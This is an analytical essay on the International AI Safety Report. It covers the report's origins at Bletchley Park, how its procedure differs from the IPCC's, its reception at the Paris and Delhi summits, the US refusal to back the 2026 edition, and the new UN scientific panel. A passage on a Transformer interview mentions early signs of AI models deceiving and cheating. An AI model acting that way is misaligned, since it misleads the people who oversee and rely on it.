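# How the International AI Safety Report was received, and how far the comparison with the IPCC holds

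## What the report is and what it took from the IPCC

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. General-purpose AI means systems, such as ChatGPT and its competitors, that can do many different tasks, including writing, coding and analysing images. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, chairs the report, and about 30 countries nominate experts to comment on its drafts. The British government commissioned it in 2023, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-linked body that has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The report and the IPCC work in very different ways, and much of the argument about the report is about whether the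 comparison is a good one.

### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement of 2 November, sets out its mandate. The countries at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to support an independent report on the capabilities and risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models of the time. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat. The writers were to summarise existing research without adding their own, make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and publish before the next summit. Rishi Sunak (2023), then prime minister, told the delegates in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that the founding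 of the IPCC had inspired the idea.

An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. It drew on the work of 75 experts and warned that research on general-purpose AI was "not yet settled science". The first full edition was published under the present title on 29 January 2025 and presented at the Paris summit that February. About 100 experts worked on it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), shortly before a summit in India. Between the yearly editions, Bengio's team issues Key Updates, short publications that revise part of the text.

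For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. More than 30 people wrote this edition, most of them at universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations.

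The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UK has agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find the report a long-term international home. They had evidently not found one by February 2026, since the British Crown still owned the copyright and the British institute still ran the administration.

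### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC's authors assess what other scientists have published, and the IPCC does no research of its own. The "panel" consists of government representatives, who make the main decisions in plenary sessions. IPCC (2024) lists 195 member states.

Governments settle what an IPCC assessment will cover before authors start writing it. They decide whether to produce an assessment and on what timetable, as De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* explains. Experts at a scoping meeting then draft an outline with chapter titles, and the member governments agree on it, along with a budget and a work plan.

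Next, according to *Preparing Reports*, the IPCC's description of its procedure, governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau, a steering group that the governments elect, chooses from the nominees. It looks for a range of disciplines and a balance between richer and poorer countries. The authors then review the literature, giving priority to peer-reviewed research. They may also use reports from governments and industry if they take responsibility for checking the quality.

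Outside experts review the first draft of an IPCC report, and both experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors do not skip any comments.

IPCC reports also use graded terms for their key findings. One scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, reflects the amount of evidence and how far it agrees. A second scale expresses probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90. An official with no training in climate science can therefore tell a firm finding from a tentative one.

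Last comes endorsement by governments, for which IPCC (2024) has three levels:

- "Acceptance" applies to the long underlying report. Governments agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating the wording.
- "Adoption" applies to the synthesis report, which draws the separate volumes of a cycle together. Governments discuss it section by section.
- "Approval" applies to the summary for policymakers. Delegates go through it line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, until they agree on the text.

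The authors take part in the approval session to make sure that no change to the summary contradicts the underlying chapters. They may also adjust the chapters afterwards to keep them consistent with the summary that governments approved.

A full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford, that the process creates enough political buy-in for the findings to pass directly into national and international policy. They also report the standing complaint that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of compromise. Governments can still leave, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it was withdrawing from the IPCC. The IPCC replied that participation remains voluntary and open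 to every UN member, with or without a formal announcement.

### How Bengio's team makes the AI report

The rules for the AI report are much shorter. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for the first edition. The chair makes the final decision on the scope, who joins the writing group and the content, including the final wording. The published editions instead attribute full discretion to the writing team as a whole. On either description, no government has a say over the text.

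Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. The countries that attended the Bletchley Park summit nominate its members, and so do the UN, the European Union (EU) and, since the first full edition, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Some members are officials and others are academics; in 2024 the American member worked at the Department of Commerce and the Chinese member at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. When members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a consensus, and the chair decides if they cannot find one. A member who still objects may ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. The Irish representative did so in 2024, and Pouget and colleagues quote the concern that the interim report's tone was "excessively negative".

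For the 2026 edition, specialists commented on early versions of the chapters. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, a group of senior academic advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. Unlike the IPCC's rules, the UK rules don't require a published answer to each comment, so outsiders have little evidence of what a company or government asked for and whether it got it.

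The report's standard of evidence is also deliberately looser than the IPCC's. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite high-quality work that no journal has reviewed. They must make clear where experts agree, and where and why they disagree, but the rules don't prescribe a scale of confidence or likelihood like the IPCC's.

Pouget and colleagues wrote that the UK set these rules unilaterally, whereas the UK government says that the chair and the panel agreed on them. The rules were ready within three months of the summit, but the IPCC took far longer to produce its own. Târziu (2024), in *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*, writes that the IPCC's founders began with no clear procedure, used the World Meteorological Organization's rules when in doubt, and had their own set only by March 1991.

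| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The Bureau selects scientists, mainly from lists that governments and observer organisations draw up | The chair appoints the writers |
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary line by line and accept the full report | None; government nominees comment and the chair decides |
| Sources | Published literature, with priority for peer-reviewed work | Published literature of high quality, including work without peer review |
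| Cycle length | Five to seven years | About one year, with Key Updates in between |
| Membership | 195 states; the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2026 | No member states; about 30 countries and the EU, OECD and UN nominate advisers |

The most important difference in the table is government approval. A government that has approved an IPCC summary has agreed to its wording and will find it awkward to dispute the findings later. Governments make no such commitment to the AI report, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Any of them can ignore or reject the report without going back on its word. Not needing their approval lets Bengio's team work faster and keep its editorial independence. Thirty governments probably could not negotiate a text on AI line by line and still publish it every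 year.

### The calls for an "IPCC for AI"

The comparison was in circulation before the summit. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considered four kinds of international body that AI might need. Its co-authors, who included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, named the IPCC as a possible model for one of them, a "Commission on Frontier AI". They argued that experts disagreed about what advanced AI would bring, and that states would struggle to act together without some shared account. They also argued that certain dangers might call for international action before any damage had occurred.

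They acknowledged that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI to assess, whereas 234 scientists had written the latest IPCC assessment from some 14,000 papers. They also expected political interests to intrude if states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, because there would be no discipline as robust as climate science to act as a buffer. If legitimacy was the main concern, a commission could copy the IPCC's line-by-line approval. But the pace of the technology might instead call for advisory panels that were "less institutionalized and politically authoritative", which fairly describes the effort Bengio went on to chair.

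Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt made the best-known appeal that October in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published in the *Financial Times*. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running another AI company, Inflection, and Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google. They argued that lawmakers did not understand what AI was, how fast it was developing or where the main risks lay, and needed to before regulating it. An expert body could tell them which models existed, what those models could do and how advanced they might be in three years. Since companies did much of the leading research, the body would also give them a trusted place to report to, and so create an expectation of openness before any law required it.

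Eight days later the two published a fuller plan with five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for a panel with members from around the world, stable funding and a remit limited to safety and security. The panel would have no regulatory authority, and it would protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel able to share detailed information. These terms would have suited the companies, which is a reason for some caution about the proposal, but they would have shared little with a panel they did not trust.

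These proposals were modelled on only part of the IPCC. Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that computer scientists and researchers, "rather than political appointees or diplomats", would staff and lead their panel. They also wrote that it would work "in the same way" as the IPCC, meaning that it would gather existing research instead of conducting its own. They left out the government delegates who agree the outline, elect the Bureau and approve the summary. They admired the scientific authority of IPCC assessments, but governments take those assessments seriously partly because of the delegates' involvement.

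The AI report also borrowed selectively from the IPCC. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as "inspired by" the IPCC's work, and the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* had used the same word for the report's guiding principles in February 2024. The word is accurate in that the report reviews existing research, draws on experts nominated by many countries and does not recommend policy. In one respect, the report is even less like the body that Suleyman and his co-authors wanted, because its writers rely on published sources and have no special channel for company data. Most objections to the comparison, however, concern AI itself more than the report's procedure. Pouget and colleagues had raised the four main ones by August 2024: the science is unsettled, companies hold key data, capabilities change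 fast, and the leading states are rivals.

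## The Paris summit of February 2025

Two weeks after the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out, governments met in Paris and had their first chance to use it. Ministers had praised the report warmly on publication, and hardly anyone at the summit said its findings were wrong. But ministers there talked mostly about investment, and the final statement, which 58 countries signed, does not mention the report.

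### The reception before the summit

The only formal dissent from the interim report of May 2024 came from Ireland. Ciarán Seoighe, a senior official at the country's science funding agency and a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, complained that the report's tone was "excessively negative", and Bengio printed the complaint at the back of the report. Seoighe was not opposed to the project, which he had called crucial in a Business Post interview before publication, *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*.

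Seoighe feared that the draft's language could leave readers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this would weaken its effect on policymakers, even though the draft acknowledged that the future of AI was not predetermined. In a second entry he asked for more on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. No other member of the 32-person panel took up the offer to record a differing view, but this is only weak evidence of agreement.

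By January 2025 Seoighe seemed largely satisfied. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he said that the team had dealt with the objection about rights in later drafts. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had also joined the core writing group. He now defended the focus on risks, saying that the job was to ask what could go wrong and leave policy to the policymakers. By his own account, he had changed the content even though he had no veto as a panel member.

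Pouget and colleagues made a related criticism in August 2024, writing that the interim report dealt only with risks, while many countries and companies cared at least as much about benefits. They thought a narrow focus on advanced AI could frustrate governments that were more worried about missing out on the technology. Among the major powers, they named China and France, which was due to host the next summit.

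The British and French governments welcomed the full edition when it appeared on 29 January 2025. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, called it "the global handbook on AI safety". Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, praised the work of Bengio's team and wanted it to continue "in the long term in the general interest". Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, expected the report to give decision-makers the evidence they needed to "seize the opportunities of AI".

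Both ministers presented safety as a condition for something else. Chappaz called it a foundation for trust and adoption, and Kyle began with economic growth. A minister risks little by offering praise in a press release, and this praise was compatible with the agenda France had prepared for Paris.

### Where the report appeared in Paris

The French renamed the AI Safety Summit the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Almost a thousand people from business, government and civil society came to the Grand Palais on the first day, 10 February. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced InvestAI, a programme which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster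 EU response to AI challenges* puts at €200 billion.

Bengio presented the report several times that week, but all the recorded occasions were at events surrounding the summit. On 6 February he spoke at the École normale supérieure, according to AFP's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* lists a presentation by him among the highlights of the Science Days, two days of academic conferences before the leaders arrived. On 11 February, while heads of government met, he was at a round table that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique held with Microsoft and others. The UK government's statement that the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit" is true if the summit includes these surrounding events.

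At the École normale supérieure, Bengio went well beyond the report's text. AFP quotes him as saying his greatest fear was that "humanity could disappear within 10 years". He also called for heavier international regulation, and said he did not know how people would get through this without government intervention. Five days later, he told the round table that the report "doesn't make any recommendations" and sets no priorities (Van de Blankevoort, 2025, *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*).

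He was giving his own opinion on the first occasion and describing the report on the second, so he did not contradict himself, but a listener could easily confuse the two. A government that disliked regulation had some reason to see the report as the work of a campaigner, however carefully the writers had kept policy out of it. This is a weakness of giving the chair the final say. The standing of an IPCC assessment depends less on what any one person tells the press.

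Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the Carnegie and Oxford paper, gives the harshest account of the summit itself. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, he writes that the organisers relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Companies presented their safety frameworks at events that participating organisations had hurriedly arranged in hotels around the city. In his view, discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised", including discussion of the harms AI was already causing.

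Ó hÉigeartaigh could be expected to be disappointed, since he counts himself among the people who had wanted Paris to continue the work of Bletchley Park. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open source technology, was delighted with the summit but describes the report's place in it similarly. OpenUK's *AI Action Summit / Sommet pour l’action sur l’IA AI Openness Report* (2025) calls the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach, which "looked to tools not rules". The phrase was the slogan of ROOST, a collection of open source safety software that launched in Paris with about $30 million. The same verdict appears in the online library of AI for Good, a programme of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, but the wording is OpenUK's, so it is not evidence of the ITU's own opinion.

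These two accounts come from opposite sides, so it is fairly safe to believe them where they agree. They differ on the mood. Ó hÉigeartaigh remembers an opening address that dismissed existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) as science fiction, while OpenUK reports that Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot opened the first day with talk of "science fiction becoming science reality".

Fu Ying, China's most prominent speaker on the subject, was more engaged than some of the coverage suggested. A former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London, she shared a panel with Bengio at a Tony Blair Institute side event, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She thanked him for a "very, very long" document, as the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported, and added that she had not finished the Chinese translation,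 which ran to some 400 pages. OpenUK shortened this to "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read").

Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, gives a different account. She writes that the report "received much attention in China", and highlights its point that the decisions of societies and governments will determine AI's path. She disagreed with Bengio about open source models, which developers publish for others to inspect and modify. She argued that openness helps people find and fix flaws. Bengio replied that it also helps criminals, but granted that outsiders could spot safety problems more easily in DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had shaken the industry that January, than in ChatGPT.

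Fu also blamed the hostility between Washington and Beijing for holding back cooperation on safety. Rivalry between the leading states is one of the four standard objections to an IPCC for AI, and she plainly thought it a serious obstacle. Even so, Chinese readers had a translation of the report within two weeks, and Fu, a former Chinese official, debated its contents in public with the chair.

### The statement and the refusals to sign

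Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the leaders' statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories name science as one of three principles behind their actions. They commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and note the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They also reaffirm their commitment to an independent scientific panel on AI at the UN. They do not mention the International AI Safety Report, although it had come out of the same two summits.

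The omission probably dates from before the summit, though the reason for it is unclear. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the EU's member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, the day of Bengio's talk at the École normale supérieure. The drafters must have settled most of the wording by then.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance gave the American view of AI policy in a speech on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He wanted international rules that would encourage the technology, and he warned foreign governments against "tightening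 the screws" on American companies.

That was an argument about regulation in general, and the Law Gazette noted that the administration declined to say why it rejected the statement. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion contributed to the rejection. He also cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. If they did, they got only the first. The signed text has nothing on existential risk, but it has a passage on AI and energy and several references to the UN.

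The British objection was nearly the reverse. A government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The UK did sign summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. That July, Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, repeated the government's reasons for not signing the declaration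 almost word for word.

Neither government was rejecting the report when it refused to sign the statement, which did not mention it, and Britain was still paying for the report's secretariat. The list of signatories supports this reading. Of the 30 countries that had nominated someone to the panel for the interim report, 24 signed in Paris, including China. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have no obvious position on AI safety in common.

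### Two readings of the new agenda

In a statement published by Anthropic, the company's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and asked for the next one not to repeat it. One of his three concerns was economic. He thought very powerful AI could change the labour market more than anything in history, and that governments should use their resources to measure the effects and later make policy to share the benefits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many civil society groups were extremely disappointed. The capabilities of the best models had grown enormously since the Bletchley Park summit, but the leaders in Paris preferred to talk about going faster.

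Others thought the change overdue. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised Vance for rejecting European regulation based on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful. OpenUK welcomed the shift "from safety to solutions" and argued that developers could manage risks better with shared software than with restrictive laws. Some people its chief executive met in Paris complained that even this summit had too much talk, and wanted regulators and funders to "get on with it".

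Some people fit neither camp. The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the end of rhetoric about existential threats but also considered the summit a missed opportunity, in their case for global governance. Macron wanted to cut red tape, but after Vance had left he told the closing session that trustworthy AI needed regulation, according to the German broadcaster DW.

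Most of this dispute was about what governments should do while the size of the risks is uncertain. Vance feared that they would regulate too early, and the campaigners feared that they would act too late. The report sets out the evidence, but by design it does not assess which mistake would be worse. Even so, both sides made surprisingly little use of it. OpenUK found the report out of step, but it was objecting to the report's priorities and did not dispute its evidence. Governments had never approved the text, so they could leave it out in Paris.

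The people who discussed it seriously were mostly specialists. At the round table on 11 February, the panellists came from Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. According to Van de Blankevoort, all agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of a global scientific consensus on AI risks and how to evaluate and reduce them. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton mentioned the IPCC as one of several models for building a consensus. The panel saw unsettled science as a reason to set up something like the IPCC, whereas critics of the comparison think it would make an IPCC for AI fail. Denise Wong of the Singaporean institute described Bengio's report as a first step.

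### What governments did next

Governments did not abandon the report after the poor showing in Paris. Bengio stayed on as chair, and the UK kept the secretariat. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told the round table that her organisation would contribute to future editions, and she rejected the idea that safety stood in the way of prosperity. For the second edition, 29 countries nominated panel members (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*), one fewer than for the first.

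Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the next summit back to safety, because a meeting that also had to cover growth, inclusion and present harms would produce only watered-down results. He wanted a separate process for the security risks of the most advanced models. He argued that international cooperation realistically needed American support, and that a narrower focus should make that support easier to win. Bengio's team did narrow the report's 2026 edition to emerging risks, though for different reasons, and the United States still declined to back it.

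## The 2026 edition without the United States, and the UN panel

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 without American backing. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. China, the UK and the EU backed it, along with more than two dozen other countries and organisations. The US Department of Commerce, whose name had appeared in the 2025 edition, did not respond to questions about the decision, and the reason is still unknown.

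Governments do not approve the report's text, so backing it commits them to very little, and the US refusal was largely symbolic. Bengio still regretted it, because "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". Critics of the comparison with the IPCC had expected rivalry between the leading states to rule out a common assessment. China stayed in, but the United States left after supporting the project for two years.

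The administration was certainly avoiding international commitments in general, and it may also have disliked the text. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 66 bodies that President Trump told the government on 7 January to leave. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", so he may have objected to the report's subject as well. But a government that rejects a project outright does not usually comment on its drafts, so the decision may have come late.

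### The Delhi summit

Other governments received the second edition much as they had the first. An official quoted in the launch press release, distributed by PR Newswire, welcomed a "strong scientific evidence-base" for decisions about AI. An Indian statement in the same release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, was supportive but had different priorities. It tied safety in India and the Global South to "inclusion, safety and institutional readiness" and called for fair access to computing power and data. India, which was about to host the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, was asking for things that the report no longer covered in much depth, because Bengio's team had just narrowed its scope to emerging risks.

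The state-owned China Daily covered the edition respectfully. It stressed that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and ended by quoting Clare, one of the report's lead writers, who urged policymakers to understand the "potentially quite wild situation that we're in".

Bengio was more guarded than he had been before the Paris summit, when he called for heavier regulation. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the AI publication Transformer, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that it was now up to policymakers to act. The interviewer mentions early signs of deception and cheating by AI models.

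### A panel at the United Nations

By then the UN was setting up its own scientific body. An advisory group to Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended one in 2024, and the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution provided for 40 experts to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all member states would discuss policy in light of the panel's findings.

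The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. The United States could have asked for a vote but did not. At the same meeting, it forced a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

Six months later the United States did ask for a vote, on the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the panel. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for a three-year term by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a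 "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to stay away from technologies that would determine "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

The American objection was partly about China. According to Newsday, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres had already described the selection, saying that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel has two Chinese members and two American members, both of whom are university professors.

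The argument about authority applies better to the Dialogue than to the panel. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from the UN's information service for Western Europe, explains that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. America's allies in Europe and Asia evidently did not share its fears, since they voted with China and Russia. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom the Ukrainian delegate linked to a state-owned bank.

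Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. It is much broader than the International AI Safety Report, with seven subjects that include education, agriculture, the economy, human rights and child safety as well as the security of AI systems. The panel's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes what Bengio's other team calls the "evidence dilemma": governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may be too late.

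The panel makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs chose this because recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. The UK placed the same restriction on the International AI Safety Report in 2023. The panel is still critical of the leading powers. Its members point out that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent.

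Chinese institutions welcomed the result. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the UN for offering countries an alternative to "talking past each other". The United States did send a representative to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth.

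### How much say governments should have

In August 2024, before the UN had settled on a design, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would write one with its member states, as the IPCC does, taking several years and covering benefits as well as risks. Independent scientists would write the other every year, covering only the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions.

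They argued that no single body could do both jobs. Officials who have helped write an assessment are more likely to accept it and act on it, and they get to know each other along the way. But negotiation takes time and is most likely to distort the uncertain judgements, such as forecasts, that matter most for advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to formally request the annual report and draw on its technical depth, which would give the report some political standing. They warned against tying the report too closely to the UN, because a dispute there could hold up the scientists.

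The UN panel is fairly close to the purely scientific process that Pouget and colleagues had advised the UN against. They thought such a process might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Among the existing bodies they considered, the panel most resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose drafts governments review but do not approve. They thought this arrangement worked partly because radiation science is stable and the committee avoids economic questions. Neither is true of AI. Scientists now control two annual reports, one headed by Bengio and the other jointly headed by him, and there is no annual report that governments negotiate.

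Rivalry between Washington and Beijing does not explain this outcome very well. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to have a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited role in guiding the panel's administration. The countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any such role. Most of those countries have approved IPCC summaries line by line for decades, so they cannot have thought that government involvement always ruins science. CSIS describes a similar split and adds that the emphasis on sovereignty raises questions about the influence of non-democratic states.

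The negotiators settled on a vague text. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel has no plenary, and its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules. On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

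The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which an advisory council would review the annual report and add footnotes, while the experts kept control of the drafting. The International AI Safety Report already lets members of its Expert Advisory Panel record dissent in footnotes. A footnote doesn't give a government a veto, but it lets readers see the objection.

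Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, would reject most of these designs. In a Fox News commentary after the Bletchley Park summit, she responded to Eric Schmidt's call for an IPCC for AI by arguing that the IPCC politicises science. She objected that government representatives shape its final text and that its summary for policymakers is exaggerated to promote alarm. She also doubted that China or the EU, if given seats on an international panel, would treat American companies impartially, and pointed to the billions of dollars in fines the EU had imposed on Amazon, Google and Meta.

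Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) fear the opposite bias, toward understating risk. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draws on a workshop of 22 experts, who liked the idea of a body that would compare independent risk models as the IPCC does. But the paper notes that the IPCC's consensus rule has exposed it to pressure from governments that want conservative estimates, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI body to come under similar pressure, since developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

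Both criticisms depend on governments influencing the text, but in opposite directions. Melugin gives no example of delegates making a summary more alarming, and Jackson and colleagues do not trace any particular understatement to an approval session. Understatement is easier to explain, though, because delegates who cannot agree on a line can soften it or leave it out, and omissions seldom make a text more alarming. Government approval is therefore more likely to make a text on AI too mild than too alarming.

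Keeping governments out of the drafting does not settle whether the panel is independent, however. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

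Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel played down disagreement among its members. Forty experts from many disciplines are bound to disagree, and the panel's mandate includes recording where they do. Yet readers learn only that "no member endorses every point". Tucker and colleagues ask for a published method, calibrated terms for confidence, and a standing committee on conflicts of interest. Some of this would bring the panel closer to the IPCC, which already has graded terms and a committee that reviews confidential disclosures. They say they have no evidence that the panel has been captured. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she can hardly be hostile to the idea. Their complaint about procedure seems right, though a first report produced in under five months was likely to have gaps.

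Salvaggio (2026) has a different complaint, summed up in his title, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He does approve of one passage, where the panel traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

### Rivalry over climate and over AI

The claim that rivalry sets AI apart from climate change has looked weaker since January 2026, when Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, including the IPCC. *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) links the decision to Trump's views on global warming.

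Whether the United States has left the IPCC is partly a matter of definition, because the IPCC has no formal exit procedure, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal explains. A government leaves by no longer attending meetings, nominating authors or contributing money. The United States had already stopped doing all three in 2025, when it missed a plenary session for the first time since the IPCC was founded in 1988. It had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions over the years, but gave nothing in 2025. However, Carbon Brief found 55 authors from American institutions working on the next assessment, some with travel money from philanthropists.

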